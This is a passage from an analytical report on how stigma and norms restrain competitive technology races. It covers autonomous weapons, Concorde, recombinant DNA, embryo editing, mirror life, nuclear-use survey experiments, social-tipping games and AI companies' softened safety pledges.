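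This line is harder to police than the one around landmines. A landmine can be photographed and identified, but a drone that chooses its own target may look the same as one with a human pilot. Public information often does not show how much a person was involved in a particular attack. Campaigners also had few victims to point to at first, although autonomous weapons are now appearing in wars such as the one in Ukraine.

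In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set a precedent by banning lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. Autonomous weapons were a main subject of the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven, including Brazil and Austria, proposed formal treaty negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the consensus rule, an objection from any one of the 128 members would have been enough to block them.

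The conference agreed instead that government experts would spend two years developing an international instrument and would recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, since governments had previously agreed only to discuss the subject. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

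Some observers want governments to prepare for talks outside the convention, as Canada did with landmines. Such talks would have enough support to produce a treaty, but the leading military powers would probably stay out. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated the landmine ban outside the United Nations. Countries that rejected the ban changed their conduct most where they had little need for mines, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more useful. A drone that can finish an attack alone is valuable when the enemy jams its link to the pilot. Companies are also moving towards military work, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in 2025. A treaty without the main producers might still discourage exports and worry some investors, but it would have to overcome a military demand that landmine campaigners hardly faced in 1997.

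## Civil technologies that were slowed or abandoned

Restraint should be easier with civilian technologies than with weapons, because a government or firm that gives one up may lose money or prestige but does not risk losing a war. Even so, governments raced to build supersonic airliners for national standing, and scientists still race each other for credit.

### Supersonic airliners

In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was working on a similar aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144. President Kennedy announced an American programme in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am revealed that it had reserved six Concordes. Boeing won the contract with a design larger and faster than Concorde, and the government agreed to pay most of the development costs. Supporters warned that without the programme the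 United States would lose its lead in building airliners.

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 military jets made several booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months to test how residents would react. About a quarter of those interviewed said they could not learn to live with the noise. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. Economists doubted that the supersonic airliner the US government was funding would ever repay the public's money, and some scientists feared its exhaust would damage the ozone layer. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204, and the Senate 51 to 46, to stop funding it.

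The votes were so close that cost, noise and environmental fears may each have been necessary to the result. But Congress only withdrew a subsidy. Boeing could still have built the aircraft with private money and did not, which suggests that the aircraft would have struggled commercially even without the protests.

Both rivals continued. The Tu-144 flew two months before Concorde, but it carried passengers for only seven months in 1977 and 1978. Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. Boeing sold more than a thousand of its slower 747s. The United States lost little by leaving the race, which fits Grace's doubt that racing always benefits the racer.

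Disapproval had a clearer effect on where supersonic aircraft could fly. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) links the ban to surveys of public opinion about noise. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban by 3 December. The agency missed the deadline and published a proposal on 2 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

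The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An aircraft could fly faster than sound over land if its boom raised the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*. Concorde's boom raised it by close to 2 pounds per square foot. The rule was still pending on 25 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), and the FAA aims to finalise it and a second noise rule by mid-2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by November 2026, so the ban still applied.

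This is a partial reversal, because the proposal retains the original objection to noise and drops only the assumption that supersonic flight must be loud. But the title of Trump's order, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", appeals to the same national competition that Congress declined to fund in 1971.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years the technique was simple enough for many laboratories to use, and it could lead to scientific fame and new medicines.

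In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. About 140 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar rules in June 1976.

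Nobody is known to have broken the pause. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their leaders knew each other. The people asking for the pause were among those who would have gained most by carrying on, so others had little reason to suspect a trick. The request covered only particular experiments, which left plenty of other work to do, and researchers expected to wait only months. Laboratory workers would also have been the first to catch a dangerous new germ, so they had selfish reasons to comply as well as the fear of professional disapproval.

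The same features made the pause short. The scientists who called for it wanted to do the research, and they had asked for a delay until a meeting rather than until someone proved the work safe. Scientists often remember Asilomar as a model of self-government, but the historian Luis Campos calls it "incredibly messy and human" in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants started drawing up guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. As years passed without an accident, NIH relaxed its rules.

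Competition soon tested the rules that replaced the pause. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the gene for rat insulin. The San Francisco team used a carrier for the gene that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The next year the Harvard group had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, a new company, beat the Harvard group by building the gene chemically, which the rules did not cover. Meanwhile, the Soviet biological weapons programme was secretly using genetic engineering.

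### Heritable genome editing

Editing the genes of a human embryo could prevent an inherited disease, but the child would pass the changes, including any mistakes, to later generations. An international summit declared in 2015 that proceeding would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried, although clinics could already prevent infection by washing the father's sperm. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, hailed a breakthrough on its website and then deleted the article. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court found that he had forged ethical approval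 and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then a third edited child had been born.

He evidently expected admiration, since he had hired a publicist and given reporters early access. The norm was less clear at the time than his punishment later made it look. In 2017 the US National Academies had said that trials might be acceptable one day, under strict conditions, and several foreign scientists knew about his plans but did not expose them. Disapproval did not prevent the births, but it meant that He was disgraced for being first.

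In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a global moratorium on heritable embryo editing. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said that summer that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have started a pregnancy. Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found policies for 96 countries. By 2020, 75 of these countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. Panke and Petersohn would expect this lack of imitators after a punished breach. But demand is also small, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening their embryos instead.

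Investors were less wary by 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to study embryo editing. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. The companies said they would first show that editing was safe, so they did not openly reject the 2015 standard. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, where the law might be more permissive. Neither company had reported a pregnancy by the end of 2025.

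### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the other form. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia and recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards making one. Mirror cells might manufacture long-lasting drugs, and building one might reveal something about the origin of life. Ornes quotes one participant, John Glass: "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool". Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

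Chemists had pointed out in 1992 that natural defences would not work against mirror organisms, but the danger seemed too remote to study at the time. From 2019 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, investigated it with funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman, also hoping Esvelt was wrong, then asked ecologists and immunologists. According to Glass, the 2019 workshop had included no specialists in immunology or infectious disease.

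A growing group tried and failed to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names two of its members, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had once hoped to help create such cells. Adamala, who had shared in the foundation's 2019 grant, told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report. Immune systems, and the viruses and predators that kill bacteria, mostly recognise molecules by shape. Mirror bacteria might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance, and most antibiotics would probably fail. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), the scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence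 that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

Funders responded quickly. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that American, Chinese and European projects have shrunk or ended, and that several American funders refuse to pay for research aimed at mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In *Mirror Life* (March 2026), the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board urged governments to define red lines, perhaps through a dedicated global forum.

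In July 2026 the American government put the creation of mirror organisms among the experiments it will not fund, under ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026). The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today (2026). It does not outlaw privately funded work, according to the training organisation CITI Program. There is also no binding international ban, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

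Some scientists dispute the danger. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with natural ones. David Perrin, a Canadian biochemist, says short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Neither man is known to be building a mirror organism, and no research group is, according to BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

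Scientists disagree more about the steps that would lead to mirror life. Adamala would stop research before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, thinks mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs and are still far from a living cell. Research with other aims also brings mirror life closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, announced SpudCell, an artificial cell that is made from non-living chemicals and can copy its genome and divide for a few generations. George Church, who signed the 2024 warning, has identified SpudCell as one of two significant advances, according to Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026). The other came from his laboratory, which has changed how cells assemble proteins so that the proteins can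 include non-standard building blocks.

Restraint is easier here than it was with nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), because mirror bacteria offer few benefits and no obvious strategic advantage, and nobody has made them yet. If the warning is right, anyone who made them would also suffer in the disaster, as in Grace's "suicide race", so persuading researchers of the danger may be enough to restrain them. The scientists who changed course seem to have been persuaded by the evidence rather than by fear of disgrace. But the norm has not faced a real test, because most estimates put the ability to build a mirror cell at least ten years away.

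### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, has studied three technologies whose benefits seemed enormous but which people resisted because of concern for others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives these rough estimates of what restraint cost:

| Technology | Value forgone | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
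| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests became national movements, helped by accidents |
| Covid vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get no credit for benefits |

AI Impacts' summary, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, finds that social norms can strongly discourage a technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would risk its reputation and perhaps its existence, as well as a fine. Small scientific communities also have unusual influence early on. According to the essay, the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, and papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

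Restraint can also reinforce itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that might show it. Nuclear reactors at first became cheaper as companies learned from building more of them. From about 1970, regulation and protest reduced construction, which slowed this learning and left reactors less competitive.

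Other countries did not always follow. France built many reactors while Italy closed its own. Britain ran a covid infection trial in 2021, after regulators had approved several vaccines. Stardust, a geoengineering start-up that wants to develop reflective particles for governments, raised $60 million in 2025.

AI Impacts thinks the main reason to doubt these cases is that the developers may have had little to gain. Releasing a vaccine two months earlier would have saved many lives, but might have earned its maker little extra because demand would still have been there later. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. If developers had little to gain, even a weak norm could have stopped them. AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture more of the value they create, so these cases are weaker precedents for AI than they appear from the trillions in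 the table.

### How often restraint happens

Campaigners for a pause in AI often cite such cases to show that people can turn down a tempting technology. The cases show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts describes finding candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching for cases where someone seemed to have resisted. A list made this way leaves out technologies that people condemned and developed anyway, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards's work in 1971, partly on ethical grounds, but the first IVF baby was born in 1978 and Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010.

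Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the opposite bias is more important. People remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they abandoned, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, radioactive dust and a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They may also wrongly assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. In many of his examples, however, norms had little to do with the outcome. Bureaucratic rivalry or expense ended some projects, and American buyers turned from electric cars to petrol ones partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine.

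Both biases matter less when researchers start from a list of everyone who considered a technology, whatever they later decided. Maas cites counts of about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states pursued or considered, most of which they gave up. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, roughly a quarter of the total. These counts are a much better basis for estimating a rate of restraint than a collection of successes, but the rate covers restraint of every kind, including restraint due to allied protection, foreign pressure or cost.

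Comparing contestants in the same race can help separate these causes. All three supersonic programmes faced doubts about cost, and Britain also had anti-Concorde campaigners. In 1964 a new British government wanted to cancel Concorde, but the treaty with France had no provision for withdrawal, and ministers feared that France would sue. Congress was not bound by such a treaty when it voted on the American programme in 1971. Britain's persistence therefore owed at least as much to the treaty as to any greater public enthusiasm for the race.

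## Experiments on publics and small groups

The British and American supersonic programmes differed in several ways at once, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. Experimenters can change one thing at a time. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the detail that changed. The drawback is that participants' bad choices have no real consequences, such as deaths or loss of office.

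### How strong the public's aversion is

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tested the nuclear taboo with a story in which al-Qaeda was building nuclear weapons at a site in Syria. The United States could attack the site with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the version. The polling firm YouGov recruited several hundred Americans, each of whom read one version.

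When the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45 per cent chance, about half did. More people would have approved of the nuclear strike if the president had already ordered it, close to half in the first case and about three-quarters in the second. Most Americans avoided nuclear weapons when conventional ones were as likely to work, but many changed their minds once nuclear weapons were clearly more useful, which people do not normally do with a taboo. Those who still refused mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow. That is closer to the prudent "tradition" that T. V. Paul describes than to Tannenwald's taboo.

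Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, presented a representative sample of Americans with a choice like President Truman's in 1945. In July 2015, participants read that Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

When the bombing would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 per cent of respondents preferred it to the ground war if the bombs were conventional, and 56 per cent if the weapon was nuclear. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a later exchange between the two researchers and their critics, repeats these figures. The death toll was the same, so the 11-point gap measures people's aversion to nuclear weapons as such. When the nuclear strike would kill 2 million people, almost half still preferred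 it, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. About 59 per cent said they would approve of the president's decision to use the nuclear weapon, whether it killed 100,000 or 2 million.

Those who favoured the nuclear strike had motives besides saving soldiers. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that a large majority of them said ordinary Iranians were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government. In another version of the scenario, the United States could end the war by diplomacy if it let Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role. More than 40 per cent of respondents chose to kill 100,000 people instead, which War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* interprets as a hunger for vengeance.

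*Kettles of Hawks*, a 2022 study by Dill, Sagan and Valentino, compared American, British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, and the British were the least willing. In all four countries, about half or more would support a nuclear strike that was more effective than a conventional one, but support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose. The study found little sign that people in any of the four countries followed an absolute rule against using nuclear weapons or targeting civilians.

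### When the question changes

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the Iran experiment but let some people say in their own words what the United States should do. Most rejected both the invasion and the bombing of a city, and wanted negotiations, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets instead. Many could not believe that their country would consider bombing a city. According to UMass Amherst, Carpenter's university, more than 80 per cent agreed that civilians should never be the object of an attack. People who had to think about law and ethics before choosing were much less likely to approve of the strike.

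Sagan and Valentino's forced choice measured what people would accept if the only alternative were heavy American losses. Carpenter and Montgomery's open question also let people doubt that there was no other way. People who defend racing usually say that they have no alternative, so an experiment that offers only racing or defeat assumes that this disputed claim is true. But leaders do sometimes face bad choices with no third option, and Sagan and Valentino's Iran study is the better guide to what the public would tolerate then.

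The surveys may affect the norm. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020) found that asking people for their preferences about war crimes made them understand the law less well. People were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal if they had just considered the Iran story. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase support for war crimes.

Support is also lower in many other scenarios. In a European survey described in Inkstick's *Left Unresolved Part II*, support for using nuclear weapons did not exceed 24 per cent in any of four scenarios, including retaliation for a Russian nuclear strike on NATO troops. In Russia, 64 per cent opposed even a demonstration nuclear explosion, according to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. A demonstration over empty land would kill few people or none,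 so concern for civilians does not easily explain this result. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports a later experiment, which found that Russian opinion had stayed stable despite the war in Ukraine and the Russian government's threats. Some Russians may have hesitated to share their views with a pollster, but their leaders' threats would presumably have made it easier to express warlike views.

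People can hold a principle firmly and still abandon it under pressure. In a 2024 survey of 1,500 Americans, half of them soldiers or veterans, 83 per cent said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on a populated area, according to UMass Amherst. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) examines how far pressure can shift such views, using online experiments that began in 2019. In one set, six groups of about 200 people chose between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. The paper's supplement shows that support for the strike rose from about 15 per cent to 36 per cent as the expected losses on the ground grew, though nearly two-thirds still preferred the ground war at the highest level of support. The paper concludes that people do not share one general attitude to nuclear weapons, and that much depends on the situation and the person.

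### Different reasons hidden in one answer

Goddard and Larkin argue that this literature has divided the reasons for restraint too crudely into self-interest and norms. They identify two selfish reasons for a leader to hold back, that retaliation would be terrible and that the enemy's threat to retaliate is believable. Researchers usually treat these as one reason, but a more terrible threat can be less believable. For example, a threat to destroy the whole world is more frightening than a threat to destroy one base, but harder to believe.

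Small, accurate nuclear weapons show why this matters. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with existing missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with the most precise weapons. Each explanation of restraint gives a different forecast of what such weapons would do:

| Why leaders hold back | Forecast if nuclear weapons become small and precise |
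|---|---|
| Retaliation would cause too much damage | Use becomes more likely, since both sides expect less damage |
| The enemy's threat to retaliate is believable | Use becomes less likely, since both sides' threats are easier to believe |
| All nuclear weapons are taboo | Restraint continues, since the weapons are still nuclear |
| Nuclear weapons kill too many civilians | Use becomes more likely, since fewer civilians would die |
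| People keep arguing about which norm applies | The result depends on who wins the argument |

Goddard and Larkin think most surveys treat a norm as a fixed rule that a person either feels or does not, whereas in politics people choose among several norms and use them against each other. When drones made it possible to kill one person from a distance, governments defended "targeted killing" as self-defence that spared bystanders, and the norm against assassination weakened. Participants in survey experiments do the same when they justify a nuclear strike as self-defence. Carpenter and Montgomery's reminders about law come closest to testing the effect of an argument, but participants hear no counterargument. A campaign against racing would have to persuade people who might also hear that winning the race protects their country.

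### Why officials held back anyway

The archives seem to show that officials feared a public outcry over a nuclear strike, even though the public might have accepted one. These findings are compatible because leaders act on the reaction they expect. Nixon said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused uproar at home and abroad, and General Ridgway warned that it might leave the country "friendless and isolated", according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Neither man had survey experiments against which to check his expectations. Voters of their time may also have differed from those of 2015, who had no memory of fallout in their children's milk.

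Leaders may fear disapproval abroad, which surveys of Americans about their own government's weapons cannot measure. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American policy paper of 1950, which predicted that the American people "would probably rally" behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union but that more people in Western Europe would doubt its justice. Schwartz found Americans surprisingly willing to support nuclear strikes by allied countries, so foreign disapproval may also be weaker than leaders assume. But that result covers only opinion among allies, and American officials in the 1950s worried especially about opinion in Asia.

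Public opinion seems to affect officials. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on members of the British parliament and on American and British government employees who worked on policy. Each participant played the national security adviser during a crisis in which Iran had attacked military bases with nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 of the country's troops and 6,100 local civilians. A nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons, and a conventional strike had a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81 per cent of the public would support a nuclear response, while others read that support was low.

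Participants in all three groups were significantly more willing to recommend the nuclear strike when the public supported it, and they thought their leaders were more likely to order one. After a North Korean nuclear attack, public support had a clear effect only on the British government employees. Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations take over once someone has broken the taboo. In a third scenario, about an Indian threat against Pakistan, all the groups found the threat more believable if the Indian public supported it. Expected disapproval therefore seems to restrain officials before anyone has used a nuclear weapon, but a leader who learned that the public approved might become less cautious.

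Officials also appear more averse to nuclear weapons than the public. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of 26 war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They worried about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. Their reluctance is more striking because they knew nobody would die. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about professional training may explain the difference, since these players had spent years thinking about nuclear war. A norm can therefore restrain a government even if most voters hold it weakly, as long as the people who advise and decide have absorbed it or think others have. A leader could weaken the norm by replacing those people.

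### How a minority changes a convention

A norm that depends on what people expect of each other can change quickly when those expectations change. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, observed this in ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people. In each round, randomly paired players saw the same photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned a little money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Each group soon settled on one name.

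The experimenters then introduced people who always used a different name, even at a loss to themselves. These people made up 15 to 35 per cent of a group. Minorities below about 25 per cent failed to change the convention. At that share or above, most of the other players switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

James Andreoni and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied conventions that people had come to dislike. Groups of 20 chose repeatedly between two options, and players lost money whenever they met someone who had chosen differently. Over time, more players came to prefer the option their group was not using. Whether a group switched depended largely on how much players lost by differing, and a threshold model correctly predicted 96 per cent of the outcomes.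 Many groups stayed with the old option even though nearly everyone would have gained from a change.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the new option is worth v more to every player, that a mismatch costs p, and that a share q of the group has already switched. A player then expects v − p(1 − q) from switching and −pq from staying, so switching pays only if

q > ½ × (1 − v/p)

If the penalty is no larger than the gain, anyone can profitably switch alone. If it is twice the gain, a quarter of the group must switch first, and if it is four times the gain, three-eighths must. The threshold rises towards one half as the penalty grows, so the 25 per cent in Centola's experiment is not universal. In his game neither name was better, so the threshold for a perfectly calculating player was one half. Smaller minorities could succeed because players judged the group from their own recent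 encounters. Someone who by chance met several dissenters in a row might switch, which made the next player more likely to meet a dissenter.

The social pressure that campaigners want to use against racing can also keep racing going. If a laboratory treats colleagues who call for delay as disloyal, most of its researchers may want to slow down but keep quiet about it. Andreoni's group found that players who could choose the penalty for differing from others still set it too high. Most groups abandoned the old norm after the experimenters helped everyone understand that a change would benefit them all. The anti-footbinding pledges that Mackie describes also gave families this kind of shared knowledge.

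### Disapproval and disaster in small groups

People lose by departing from conventions of this kind, but someone who hurries in a race while the others wait may win the prize. Economists have studied that temptation in public-goods games, where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone or keep the money and still profit from what the others give. In *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, David Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players in groups of four send each other points that expressed disapproval. The points reduced the recipient's earnings in some games but not in others.

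At first, disapproval without a fine raised contributions about as much as fines did, but in later rounds contributions were higher in the games with fines. This is unusually direct evidence that disapproval alone can restrain people who would profit from selfishness, and that its effect may fade unless it leads to some material loss.

Groups can fail to prevent a shared disaster even when cooperation would leave their members better off. In a 2008 experiment on climate change, Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave each of six students 40 euros. The group had to put 120 euros into a common account over ten rounds. If it fell short, everyone risked losing whatever money they had kept. When the risk was 90 per cent, a student who gave a fair share of 20 euros kept the other 20 if the group succeeded, while one who gave nothing in a group that failed kept only 4 euros on average. Even so, only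 five of ten groups reached the target at that risk. One in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten contribute towards avoiding a catastrophe. Groups usually avoided it when they knew exactly how much they needed to contribute, but most contributed too little when they knew only that the amount lay within a wide range. Players who know the threshold can see that one missing contribution might cause the catastrophe, whereas contributing a little less never seems decisive if the threshold is unknown. The same uncertainty affects a norm that limits the pace of a technology race. A visible proxy, such as a required safety test, would reduce it only if the competitors believed that the proxy was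 close to the real danger.

### War games about AI

Few experiments have examined AI races themselves. The fullest published record comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which participants act as leaders of governments and AI companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games run over four years. The facilitators observed that races tended to destabilise the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players reached international agreements but often struggled to keep them robust.

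These observations cannot show how much disapproval matters, because the facilitators did not run matching games with and without stigma, and they wrote the rules that determine how dangerous AI becomes. Players may also behave as they think the organisers want. The games are more useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out. For example, players can steal a rival's work, which makes it risky for a leader to slow down and rely on its lead. A better test would have the same kinds of players compete for the same prize, with condemnation for haste in some games and admiration for the winner in others. No such experiment on an AI race seems to have appeared by late 2026.

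### From twenty strangers to a few rivals

Thresholds from laboratory groups mean little when there are only three or four contestants. One company in four is 25 per cent of the field, but if it holds back alone, it may leave the other three to win. The dissenters in Centola's experiment were following instructions and faced no commercial pressure. A company or state that restrained itself in the hope of shifting a convention would bear the whole disadvantage until the others followed.

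Small groups do have some advantages. The players in Centola's game met strangers at random and could not negotiate, while a few states or firms can identify each other, talk for years and watch what the others do. Each also knows that its own choice matters, since one defector in a group of three can ruin an agreement that would survive one defector in a thousand. But the percentages should not carry over, because a student giving up 20 euros has far less at stake than a president who fears conquest or a founder who expects to become the richest person in the world.

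The tipping experiments apply more naturally to large groups whose disapproval might affect a company or government, such as researchers, employees and voters. A researcher deciding whether to admire haste or object to it in public mostly cares what colleagues will think. Andreoni's players faced a similar choice, and a determined minority could change what colleagues think even if the heads of the rival companies never changed their minds. The minority would still have to be large, since a quarter of a profession of 10,000 is 2,500 people. Centola's dissenters also never gave in, which may be harder for real employees with mortgages, shares in the company and offers from its competitors.

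## Observation of AI companies: promises of restraint under competition

Leaders of AI companies have had to choose between speed and restraint with billions of dollars at stake, so their conduct is a harder test of whether disapproval restrains anyone than any experiment. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements.

### Three early promises

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 that expressed concern that the last stage of developing AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI is not known to have applied the clause to any rival. It decides for itself which projects qualify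 and how close they are, so it has not had to explain why it hasn't applied the clause, and it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

In the spring of 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised in June not to develop AI for weapons. It deleted that promise in February 2025. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The promise concerned how people use AI rather than how fast companies develop it, but Google cited competition to justify dropping the promise.

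Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the most demanding promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards if a model gained dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

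Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds were vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also said that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards it expected to need later, such as protection against the most capable state hackers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive objecting to one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

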